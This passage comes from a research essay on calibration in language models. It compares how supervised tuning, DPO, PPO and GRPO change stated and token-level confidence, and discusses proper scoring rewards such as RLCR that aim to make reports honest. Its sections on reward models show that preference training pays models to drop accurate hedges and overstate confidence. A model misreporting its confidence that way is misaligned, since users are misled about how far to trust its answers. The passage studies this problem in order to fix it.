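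Some evidence suggests that base models are already poor at stating confidence. Kadavath and colleagues asked models how confident they were that they could answer a question, with replies such as 10% or 20%. The researchers had hoped that a few examples in the prompt would help on new kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they trained a separate numerical output instead. As described earlier, their base models also gave most of their own answers about a 50% chance of being true unless the prompt contained solved examples. The good calibration of base models lies mostly in how often they give each answer, so it is misleading to say that they "know" their confidence and that reinforcement learning teaches them to hide it.

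### Separating supervised tuning from preference training

GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat went through both supervised tuning and preference training, and either stage could have made them overconfident. To separate the two effects, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They again measured sampled answers. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

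This fits the view that the training objective affects calibration. The first two models learned only from log loss, which is strictly proper. DPO's loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and it has no term that compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. But this evidence comes from a single family of models, and DPO is only related to reinforcement learning, since it learns from a fixed set of compared responses and does not sample new ones during training.

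Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found nearly the opposite. They started from LLaMA-7B and measured token probabilities in three tasks: continuing ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. Supervised tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the data made it worse still. They then applied three rounds of PPO, a policy-gradient method, with a reward based on preferences, and found no significant further harm to calibration.

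Their result is weaker evidence than it may appear that reinforcement learning is harmless to calibration. To save computing power, they trained only a LoRA adapter during PPO. Adapters limited the damage in their supervised experiments, where extra passes over the data typically changed the ECE by about 0.001 with an adapter but made it visibly worse when all the parameters were tuned. PPO also began from a model that supervised tuning had already made less calibrated. The preferences came from GPT-4, which ranked responses to a fairly uniform set of instructions. A longer run on all the parameters could well have had a larger effect.

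The harm from supervised tuning is harder to dismiss. Calibration was worst after training on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions and responses that a GPT model generated from 175 starting examples. OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, did less damage. On MMLU, one pass over it left the model better calibrated than LLaMA, though later passes reversed the gain. Zhu and colleagues suspect that OpenAssistant did less damage because its responses are more varied.

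### Rewards for correct answers

Since 2024 or so, developers have relied heavily on correctness rewards, especially for mathematics and programming. These rewards favour concentrating probability on the answer most likely to be right, which should raise the model's confidence. Ma and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. The model's average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which also made confidence less useful for telling doubtful solutions from safe ones.

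The effect on calibration depends on the measure. The next table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems, including competition problems. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Positive calibration error is meant to count only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

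| Measure | Token probability, before | Token probability, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The ECE improved for both kinds of confidence because accuracy rose. If a model's confidence is always 0.98 and its accuracy goes from 50% to 60%, its ECE drops from 0.48 to 0.38. The AUROC does not rise with this kind of improvement, and it fell for both. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

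Confidence clearly rose after GRPO, but it is less certain how much overconfidence the training caused. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. A 500-token solution would reach 0.88 only if its average token had a probability of about 0.9997, so the figures probably include some adjustment for length. A probability per token has no particular reason to match the probability that the solution is right. The positive calibration error also cannot exceed the ECE, because it adds up only some of the same terms, yet for token probabilities after GRPO it is higher on all five sets of problems.

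Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured something simpler, the probability of the single token that announces the model's decision. They used Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for two kinds of task, common-sense questions and judging whether a message is safe. For each task, they trained one copy of the model with supervised log loss on the right decision and another with GRPO and a correctness reward, using the same 500 examples. The results for the largest model were:

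| Test and training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions, before | 80.5% | 16.8% | 97.3% |
| Common-sense questions, supervised | 81.3% | 6.0% | 87.3% |
| Common-sense questions, GRPO | 83.8% | 14.8% | 98.6% |
| Message safety, before | 81.8% | 17.3% | 99.1% |
| Message safety, supervised | 88.1% | 3.9% | 92.0% |
| Message safety, GRPO | 88.8% | 10.7% | 99.5% |

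A model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every group. The last column is therefore a good estimate of average confidence for a model that is nearly always overconfident. That estimate hardly changed under GRPO, so almost all of the improvement in ECE came from better accuracy, whereas supervised training lowered the model's confidence.

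Yaldiz and colleagues asked why GRPO had not reinforced better calibrated responses. They drew 64 responses per question from each Qwen3 model before training it themselves. Depending on the model and task, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the decision token a probability above 0.99, so there were almost no other responses for GRPO to reinforce. The starting models were already overconfident, so the GRPO run did not cause the overconfidence.

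In another experiment, the team replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from a different question that had led to the opposite decision. The model switched its decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability very close to 1. This suggests that the reasoning has already settled the decision by the time the model writes it, so the token's probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a conclusion much more than whether that conclusion is true.

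This helps to explain an apparent contradiction with Nakkiran and colleagues, who found base models underconfident when they reasoned step by step. The same model can be underconfident by one measure and overconfident by another. In the earlier example, 30 of a model's 50 attempts reached the right answer, so its confidence was too low by the sampling measure. But if the model gives its final answer a probability of 99% at the end of every attempt, it is badly overconfident by that measure, because a single attempt is right only 60% of the time.

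Ma and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues both started from released Qwen3 models rather than true base models. The released models had already undergone extensive further training, which *Know When You're Wrong* describes as ending with GRPO. These experiments therefore show what additional reinforcement learning does to models that are already overconfident. They don't measure the earlier change in calibration between the base and released models, which may have been larger.

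### Frontier models in 2026

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent model reports, and they describe OpenAI's before-and-after graphs as an exception that later releases did not follow. Most calibration figures for current models therefore come from outsiders, who can test only the finished model.

The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* covers a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. It lists results from February 2026 by Scale AI, a data company that runs the test's leaderboard. The calibration error there uses the model's own stated confidence:

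| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |

These figures show how large the errors of leading systems still were early in the year, though developers have since released stronger models. The measure is a variant of the ECE that squares the gap in each confidence group, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The 100 invented answers in the first section, which had an ECE of 0.09, would score 0.11 on this measure. Like the ECE, it limits how far a model's average confidence can be from its accuracy. GPT-5 Pro was right on less than a third of the questions, and its average confidence was at most about 81%.

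An error of 50 percentage points on this test does not mean that these models are off by that much in ordinary use. The test consists of questions that leading models had failed when it was created, and this selection makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident. If she gives 80% to 1,000 answers, she should get about 200 of them wrong. A test made up of only those 200 questions would show a confidence of 80% and an accuracy of zero. The effect is weaker for the models in the table, which are newer than those used for the selection, but newer models often get the same questions wrong.

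Errors in the answer key add to the problem, because a model can give a correct answer confidently, be marked wrong, and so count as overconfident. In 2025, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The test's creators partially replicated this finding.

The more accurate models in the table have smaller calibration errors, partly because higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence. The same effect lowered the ECE under GRPO. Llama 4 Maverick could have been overconfident by at most 94 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by at most 54. The table has no results for the corresponding base models, so it cannot show how much of the overconfidence came from reinforcement learning.

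### Chat format, reasoning and supervised data

A typical comparison has a base model continue a few worked examples and a chat model reply to a user. This difference in format can itself affect confidence. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier reply than when the user supplies it. The parameters and the answer are the same in both cases, so part of the measured overconfidence depends on how the conversation presents the answer. A fair test would use the same format for both models, although a base model may handle a chat format poorly.

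Step-by-step reasoning also complicates these comparisons. In the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder competition problems. A researcher who tested only one of these problem sets could have attributed whichever result they found to further training. In the experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, the supervised models announced their decisions directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first. The large difference in their calibration therefore reflects the reasoning as well as the reward. The reasoning may even account for most of the difference, because the decision probabilities were already close to 1 before GRPO began.

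Supervised tuning can improve or worsen calibration. It did much less damage than DPO in the Mistral comparison, improved calibration for Yaldiz and colleagues, and worsened it for Zhu and colleagues. All three cases used log loss, so the data probably explain much of the difference. Yaldiz and colleagues trained on right answers to the same kind of question they later tested, so the log loss applied directly to the probability they measured. Zhu and colleagues trained on Alpaca's assistant-style responses, then tested on exam questions and ordinary text such as Wikipedia. A strictly proper loss favours accurate probabilities for the data it scores, and those responses were not representative of the test text. Several passes over a small dataset can also encourage the kind of memorization that made older image classifiers overconfident.

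*Know When You're Wrong* shows more directly that suitable supervised data can help. Qwen3 models wrote their own solutions and were then trained with log loss on the correct ones. Using the models' own writing largely preserved their style and abilities. The average ECE was 0.034 after this training, compared with 0.135 after more reinforcement learning, and DPO gave a result similar to the latter. So the overconfidence of a reinforcement-trained model is at least partly reversible, and undoing it may take more than adjusting the temperature but less than returning to the base model.

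The evidence that reinforcement training worsens calibration is strongest for preference training and short answers. Preference-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had answer probabilities or sampled answers that were too extreme, and the Mistral comparison suggests that supervised tuning is not the whole cause. There is good evidence that correctness rewards raise token probabilities, but less evidence that they worsen overall calibration, since the ECE often fell as accuracy improved. Stated confidence does not reliably follow either pattern. A cleaner experiment would train separate copies of one base model on the same questions, using log loss, preferences or correctness rewards, and measure all three kinds of confidence in one format, with and without reasoning.

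## The view that models report what they are paid to report

The most direct explanation of the calibration pattern is that scoring-rule theory applies to language models much as it does to weather forecasters. On this view, developers stop using log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, and start rewarding right answers or responses that people prefer. This further training need not damage a model's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones.

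The view also implies that a strictly proper reward should produce calibrated reports even under reinforcement learning. Several teams tried training with such rewards between 2024 and 2026.

### Two answers under two kinds of training

Suppose a model is given many questions that look alike to it. Each has two candidate answers, and the more plausible one is right 70% of the time. Each question has a definite answer, so the 70% describes how well the model can infer that answer from the question. Let r be the probability that the model gives the more plausible answer.

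In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer, and the expected loss and its slope are

loss = −0.7 ln(r) − 0.3 ln(1 − r)

slope = −0.7/r + 0.3/(1 − r)

The slope is negative below r = 0.7, zero at 0.7 and positive above it, so training settles at 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for the other. With a correctness reward, the expected reward is again 0.3 + 0.4r, which rises at a constant rate.

Training changes r through its log-odds. The average push on the log-odds is 0.7 − r under log loss and 0.4r(1 − r) under the correctness reward:

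| Current r | Push from log loss | Push from the correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0 | +0.084 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | +0.036 |
| 0.99 | −0.29 | +0.004 |

Log loss moves r towards 0.7 from either side, while the correctness reward always moves it up. The upward push is weak near 1, so a training run of ordinary length may end with r at 0.98 or 0.99, but r would keep rising towards 1 with more training.

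Ma and colleagues prove a version for any number of possible responses. The expected reward is the total probability the model gives to correct responses, so it can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on one of them. They also state that every best solution has this form, which is too strong because any mixture of correct responses, such as different wordings of the same answer, earns the same reward. They add that a network's outputs change smoothly with its inputs, so a model that has become nearly certain on its training questions will be nearly certain on similar new ones, including some it gets wrong.

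Reinforcement learning does not have to push probabilities to 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward equal to correctness minus the probability that the model gave to the answer it sampled. In the example, the more plausible answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct. If the model gives that answer probability r, its average reward is 0.7 − r, and the other answer's is 0.3 − (1 − r), which is r − 0.7. When r is 0.9, these averages are −0.2 and 0.2, so a policy gradient makes the more plausible answer less likely. When r is 0.7, both averages are zero, and so is the average update. On average, each update moves the model in exactly the direction that improves its Brier score.

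To maximize her expected payment under this reward, a forecaster would choose r = 0.6, not 0.7. She would earn 0.02 on average at 0.6 and nothing at 0.7, because moving towards 0.5 reduces the amounts subtracted. A policy gradient leaves out this effect because it treats each reward as a fixed number once the program has computed it. So "models report what pays best" is not quite accurate even here, because a model's report depends on where the updates stop.

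### An answer probability can become a frequency of choice

Suppose a student takes a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers, and on one question she thinks A has a 70% chance of being right and B has a 30% chance. She should mark A, and if she took the same exam a hundred times, she should mark A every time. Her consistency would not show that she was certain. If she instead marked A 70 times and B 30 times, she should expect to be right 58% of the time instead of 70%.

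When a model is rewarded only for correct answers, its sensible policy is to always pick the likelier answer. Its answer probability then records how often it picks each answer, not how likely each answer is to be correct. Researchers can still compare that frequency with accuracy and call the difference overconfidence. The comparison matters to anyone who wants to use the probability as a forecast, but it isn't evidence that the model has misjudged its chances.

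This argument is a good defence of scoring-rule theory, because the theory never implied that rewarding choices would produce forecasts. But the argument covers only how often a model gives each answer, not its stated confidence, which limits what the theory can explain.

### Stated confidence is either unpaid or badly paid

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe a payment for stated confidence by two functions. A right answer with stated confidence c earns f(c), and a wrong one earns g(c). If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected payment is

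p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

A correctness reward has f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0, so the expected reward is p whatever c the model reports. No report is better than any other, as with the rule that always gives zero.

The theory therefore doesn't predict whether training on correctness rewards will raise a model's stated confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged. If stated confidence usually ends up too high, something else must be the cause, perhaps the text from which the model learned to write such numbers, or side effects of changing the parameters that produce its answers.

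Preference training is different, because the rater sees the stated confidence and may respond to it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models, which learn to predict which responses people prefer and then supply the reward during preference training. They took pairs of responses, one better and one worse, from a standard test set. They then compared two copies of the same response with different confidence scores added on a scale from 0 to 10, one a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher stated confidence, for both the better and the worse responses.

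Such a reward is roughly the quality of the answer plus a bonus that grows with c, the reported confidence. The bonus does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a model maximizes its reward by reporting 10 out of 10 whatever it believes. Rewarding reports this way is worse than not rewarding them at all, and scoring-rule theory predicts that the resulting error will be overconfidence.

Leng and colleagues also tested what happens when such a reward model scores stated confidence during training. They trained Llama3-8B with PPO, first in the ordinary way and then with a request for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The second version had a higher ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, across six question sets, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. For example, on common-sense questions with reasoning, the ECE was 0.193 before PPO, 0.177 after ordinary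 PPO and 0.265 after PPO with the confidence requests. The pattern was weaker for Mistral-7B. Ordinary PPO lowered the Llama model's ECE in nine of the twelve comparisons, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harmful to calibration too. So the clearest harm to the Llama model came when the biased reward applied directly to the stated number.

The bias seems to start with people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with an expression of certainty, and −1.86 to statements with an expression of doubt. Human raters also disliked hedges and did not particularly favor expressions of certainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that raters are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text, which would raise the reward for confident errors.

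Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the models tested significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. Their accuracy at identifying right answers also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. Training on such judgments rewards a model for dropping its hedges even when they are accurate.

### A proper reward for stated confidence

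If stated confidence is poor because developers pay for it badly or not at all, a strictly proper payment should improve it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier score of q:

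reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward for a wrong answer = −q²

They prove that this reward favours both the answer most likely to be right and an honest confidence in it. A short calculation shows why. If the chosen answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. In the two-answer example, the expected reward is 0.49 for the more plausible answer with 70% confidence and 0.09 for the other answer with 30% confidence. The proof extends to other strictly proper scoring rules if the correctness reward is large enough compared with the confidence penalty. No finite correctness reward is large enough for log loss, so a deliberately wrong answer can have a higher expected reward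 than an honest attempt.

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both necessary paragraphs, another third included only one, and the rest included neither, so the model often had to guess. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then its confidence. They trained it with GRPO, without the usual division by the spread of the rewards.

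They trained a second copy on the correctness reward alone and asked for its confidence only afterwards. The next table compares stated confidence on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on average across six other question sets. It also includes a separate classifier, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained with log loss to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right.

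| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

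RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while reducing accuracy only slightly. The two trained copies started with the same parameters and learned from the same questions, so this is much better evidence that the reward affects calibration than a comparison of finished models from different developers.

The correctness reward raised estimated average confidence from about 93% to about 100%, both on HotpotQA and on the other questions. The estimate is accuracy plus ECE, which approximates average confidence when a model is nearly always overconfident. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, more than confidence did, so the ECE improved. On the other questions, accuracy hardly changed, so the ECE worsened. The correctness-trained model's stated confidence was near 100% almost everywhere, and its AUROC of 0.50 means that this confidence did not separate right answers from wrong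 ones at all.

That model's token probabilities were far too high, but they still carried information about whether its answers were correct that its stated confidence did not. The average probability of the tokens in its HotpotQA answers had an ECE of 0.36, about as bad as its stated confidence, but an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's. This supports the idea that the model had useful information about whether it was right and that its training did not reward it for reporting that information.

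Most of RLCR's advantage came from the reward, and only a small part from the analysis step. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the RLCR model, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

### What RLCR leaves miscalibrated

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on the other questions conceals large differences:

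| Test | RLCR accuracy | ECE, base model | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

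On CommonsenseQA, RLCR made calibration much worse. The correctness-trained model did well there by luck, since it gave near-certain confidence on every question and this set happened to be easy. The RLCR model was probably underconfident. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence rose only from about 46% on the first to 61% on the second, while its accuracy rose by 79 points. The model seems to have learned a range of confidence that suited its training questions and adjusted it far too little for much harder or easier ones.

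The Brier scores support the same conclusion. A forecaster who gives the same probability p every time, and is right a fraction p of the time, has a Brier score of p(1 − p). On HotpotQA, stating 62% for every answer would have scored 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21 and the correctness-trained model 0.37, so most of the improvement came from reducing overconfidence across all answers, and a smaller part from telling good answers from bad ones. On the six other sets, a forecaster who knew only the model's accuracy on each set would have averaged 0.17, better than RLCR's 0.21. That forecaster has an advantage, because the model was not told those accuracies, but the gap shows how much room RLCR had to improve.

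Damani and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidences were consistent with each other. If a question has one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers across repeated attempts should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions, so it could be confident in one answer on one attempt and in a contradictory answer on the next. It was still more consistent than the correctness-trained model.

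The results also vary with the starting model. With an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after training with the correctness reward and 0.09 after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.36 and 0.23. Training on mathematics problems instead gave the Qwen2.5 model an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. RLCR can also affect accuracy. When Ma and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics was noticeably lower than with ordinary GRPO. The theorem describes the best possible policy, and doesn't guarantee that a training run will reach that policy without losing accuracy.

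### Training confidence while the answers stay fixed

RLCR changes a model's answers and its confidence together, which makes it harder to see how the reward affects the reported confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The model first answered a question, then gave a confidence from 0 to 10. The answer was treated as fixed, and only the confidence affected the training. The reward was the log score, ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the confidence divided by 10, kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty stayed finite. The model resembles a paid forecaster fairly closely, because it cannot affect the outcome and can only report on it.

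They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with PPO. A second experiment used QAMPARI, whose questions each have several right answers. The table also includes two sets of questions on which the TriviaQA model had not trained:

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| QAMPARI (separate training) | 0.532 | 0.082 | 0.605 | 0.695 |
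| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%, as expected when training doesn't target the answers. The rise in AUROC matters at least as much as the fall in ECE, because a model that wrote 6 after every answer would also have had a low ECE. The trained model instead wrote a wide range of numbers.

Transfer to CommonsenseQA was again limited. The ECE did not improve, although the stated confidence became better at ranking answers. The model had apparently learned something about which answers were doubtful, but not how much confidence to assign them on a new kind of question.

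The same training worked less well on some other models. It lowered the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.321 to 0.092 for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.362 to 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a small classifier on each model's internal activations to predict whether an answer was right. On TriviaQA, the classifier had a lower ECE than the stated confidence for every model. But the classifier for Llama-3-8B transferred worse than the stated confidence to other datasets, with an ECE of 0.210 on MedQA and 0.482 on CommonsenseQA. Reinforcement learning with a proper reward may therefore teach a model something more general than a correction fitted to one set of questions.

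### Several answers and whole paragraphs

A single answer with a single confidence leaves out most of what a forecaster might say. A doctor, for example, may want three possible diagnoses, each with a probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR to this case by having the model write several different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score of the confidences.

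The experiments used Qwen3-8B and three answers per question. The table gives the ECE for the top answer only, since the errors for whole sets are not comparable with those for single answers:

| Training | Medical diagnosis | HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness reward | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, RLCR | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness reward | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
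| Three answers, RLCR | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

RLCR worked extremely well on medical diagnosis, where several diagnoses can count as right, but errors stayed large on programming tasks. On HotpotQA, asking for three answers instead of one made the top answer's calibration much worse.

The model failed on HotpotQA because it tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 1, as if one of them had to be right. When paragraphs were missing, fewer than 30% of its sets of three answers contained the right one, so the total should usually have been far below 1. The format allowed lower totals and the reward penalized this tendency, but training did not remove it.

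The penalty may have been too small. Suppose each of the three answers has a 10% chance of being right and the model reports a probability of one third for each. Overstating the probability adds (0.33 − 0.10)², or about 0.05, to the expected penalty for each answer, while finding one more right answer earns a full point. A strictly proper reward makes the honest report the best one, but its advantage can be small compared with everything else that affects the reward.

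*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already extended the idea to ordinary prose. Llama 2 7B wrote paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A simulated reader then used each paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward was the log score of that forecast. This reward is strictly proper for the reader's probability, so the model does best by writing whatever leads the reader to a good forecast. The trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, including on scientific questions and biographies, which it had not trained on. But the best wording under this reward depends on how readers interpret it. If they discounted every stated probability, the model would get a higher reward by exaggerating.

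### How much of the improvement comes from properness

These experiments confirm that proper rewards can produce calibrated reports, as predicted, but they don't show that a reward has to be strictly proper to do so. Leng and colleagues improved calibration with a reward that isn't strictly proper. They retrained their reward model to favour high confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. Llama3-8B trained with this reward model had a lower ECE for direct answers on all six sets of questions than when trained with the original reward model and the same prompts. On common-sense questions, the ECE was 0.121 instead of 0.222. The new reward doesn't make 70% the best report for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. It only stops the model from getting a higher reward by being confident about everything, but that alone can remove much of the error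 in a badly overconfident model.

A better test would compare several strictly proper rewards. They all have the same best report, so if models reported whatever maximized their expected reward, the choice of reward would make no difference. Tan and colleagues constructed a range of such rewards, which differ in how harshly they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. One gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence. If the answer has a 0.7 probability of being right, the best report is 0.7. Reporting 0.9 instead reduces the expected reward by 0.130, while reporting 0.5 reduces it by only 0.047. With the Brier score, either error reduces it by 0.04.

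In the experiments, rewards harsher on overconfidence tended to produce less confident models, and rewards harsher on underconfidence tended to produce more confident ones. The models had therefore not reached the optimal report. Their reports depended on the penalties for mistakes as well as on the optimum, and properness determines only the optimum.

It is also misleading to say that a proper reward *restores* calibration, because the stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' base model was poor to begin with. RLCR taught it to make a new kind of report, and did not restore the calibration of its answer frequencies. In fact, the RLCR reward still pushes the answer frequency to an extreme. If the model honestly states its confidence in the two-answer example, it expects 0.49 from one answer and 0.09 from the other, and its average reward is again a straight line in r:

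0.49r + 0.09(1 − r) = 0.09 + 0.40r

Reward is highest when r, the probability that the model gives the answer, is 1. An RLCR model could therefore give the same answer every time and write "70%" after it, and only the written number would be a forecast. Rewarding one report with a proper scoring rule doesn't make another truthful, so each needs its own reward.

The models whose sizes appear above have at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, and nearly all the training used questions with answer keys. A larger model might have better information about its own chances of being right and learn to state it more easily. It might also have more ways to earn the reward without stating that information. The proper rewards worked best on questions like those in training, where a program could check every answer, but users often need a probability most when nobody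 can check the answer yet.

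## The view that pretraining calibration is statistical fitting

If a statistician fits a curve to rainfall records and the fit is good, she will get calibrated probabilities. She would not conclude that the curve was honest or had responded to an incentive. Developers pretrain base models in much the same way, with vastly more parameters. On this deflationary view, pretraining does not pay anyone for a report, so the calibration of base models shows that statistical estimation works but is little evidence about an agent that holds a belief and then chooses what to report.

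Two lines of work come close to this view. Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration as a by-product of next-token prediction. Some AI safety researchers have argued since 2022 that a reward shapes a model's behaviour without necessarily becoming the model's goal. The conclusion about agents that choose their reports is an inference from these two ideas, and it depends on how much pretraining differs from training on rewards.

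### How log loss corrects a probability

For every possible next token i, a language model computes a number zᵢ, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the text continues with token y, the log loss is

−ln(p_y) = −z_y + ln(sum of e^zⱼ over all tokens j)

The slope of this loss with respect to the logit of token i is

pᵢ − 1 if token i came next, and pᵢ if it did not

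The slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the token comes next and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives "Paris" 90%, "Lyon" 9% and "Nice" 1%, and the text continues with "Nice". The slopes are 0.90, 0.09 and −0.99. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its slope, so the logit for "Paris" falls a lot, the logit for "Lyon" falls slightly, and the logit for "Nice" rises by more than either of the others falls. Over many similar passages, the average slope for a token is its predicted probability minus its frequency, which is zero only when the two are equal.

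The probability a model gives a token is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so calculus gives the exact effect of changing each parameter. Every training example therefore gives a direction and a size of correction for every token, including tokens the model would almost never have written, without the model having to pick a token first.

A dishonest forecaster believes one probability and reports another, whereas pretraining directly adjusts a single number, the model's output probability. The network may well contain information that its output does not reflect, but the output can be calibrated without the model ever comparing possible reports and picking the one that scores best.

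### The update for a sampled "80%"

Stated confidence under reinforcement learning is a different case. Suppose a model writes "80%" after its answer and its reward is the negative of the Brier score. The reward is −0.04 if the answer is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. A policy gradient then makes "80%" more or less likely, depending on whether that reward is above or below the average.

The slope of the Brier score with respect to a reported number c is 2(c − y). After a wrong answer, y is 0 and the slope is positive, so any lower number would have scored better. The policy gradient does not use this slope, because the model samples "80%" as a piece of text, and the score has no slope with respect to a choice between pieces of text. The update rule does not treat "70%" as closer to "80%" than "10%" is, though a network may represent neighbouring numbers similarly and so move their probabilities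 together.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, work out the average update. If the model writes number i with probability πᵢ, then

average push on the logit of number i = πᵢ × (expected reward of number i − average expected reward)

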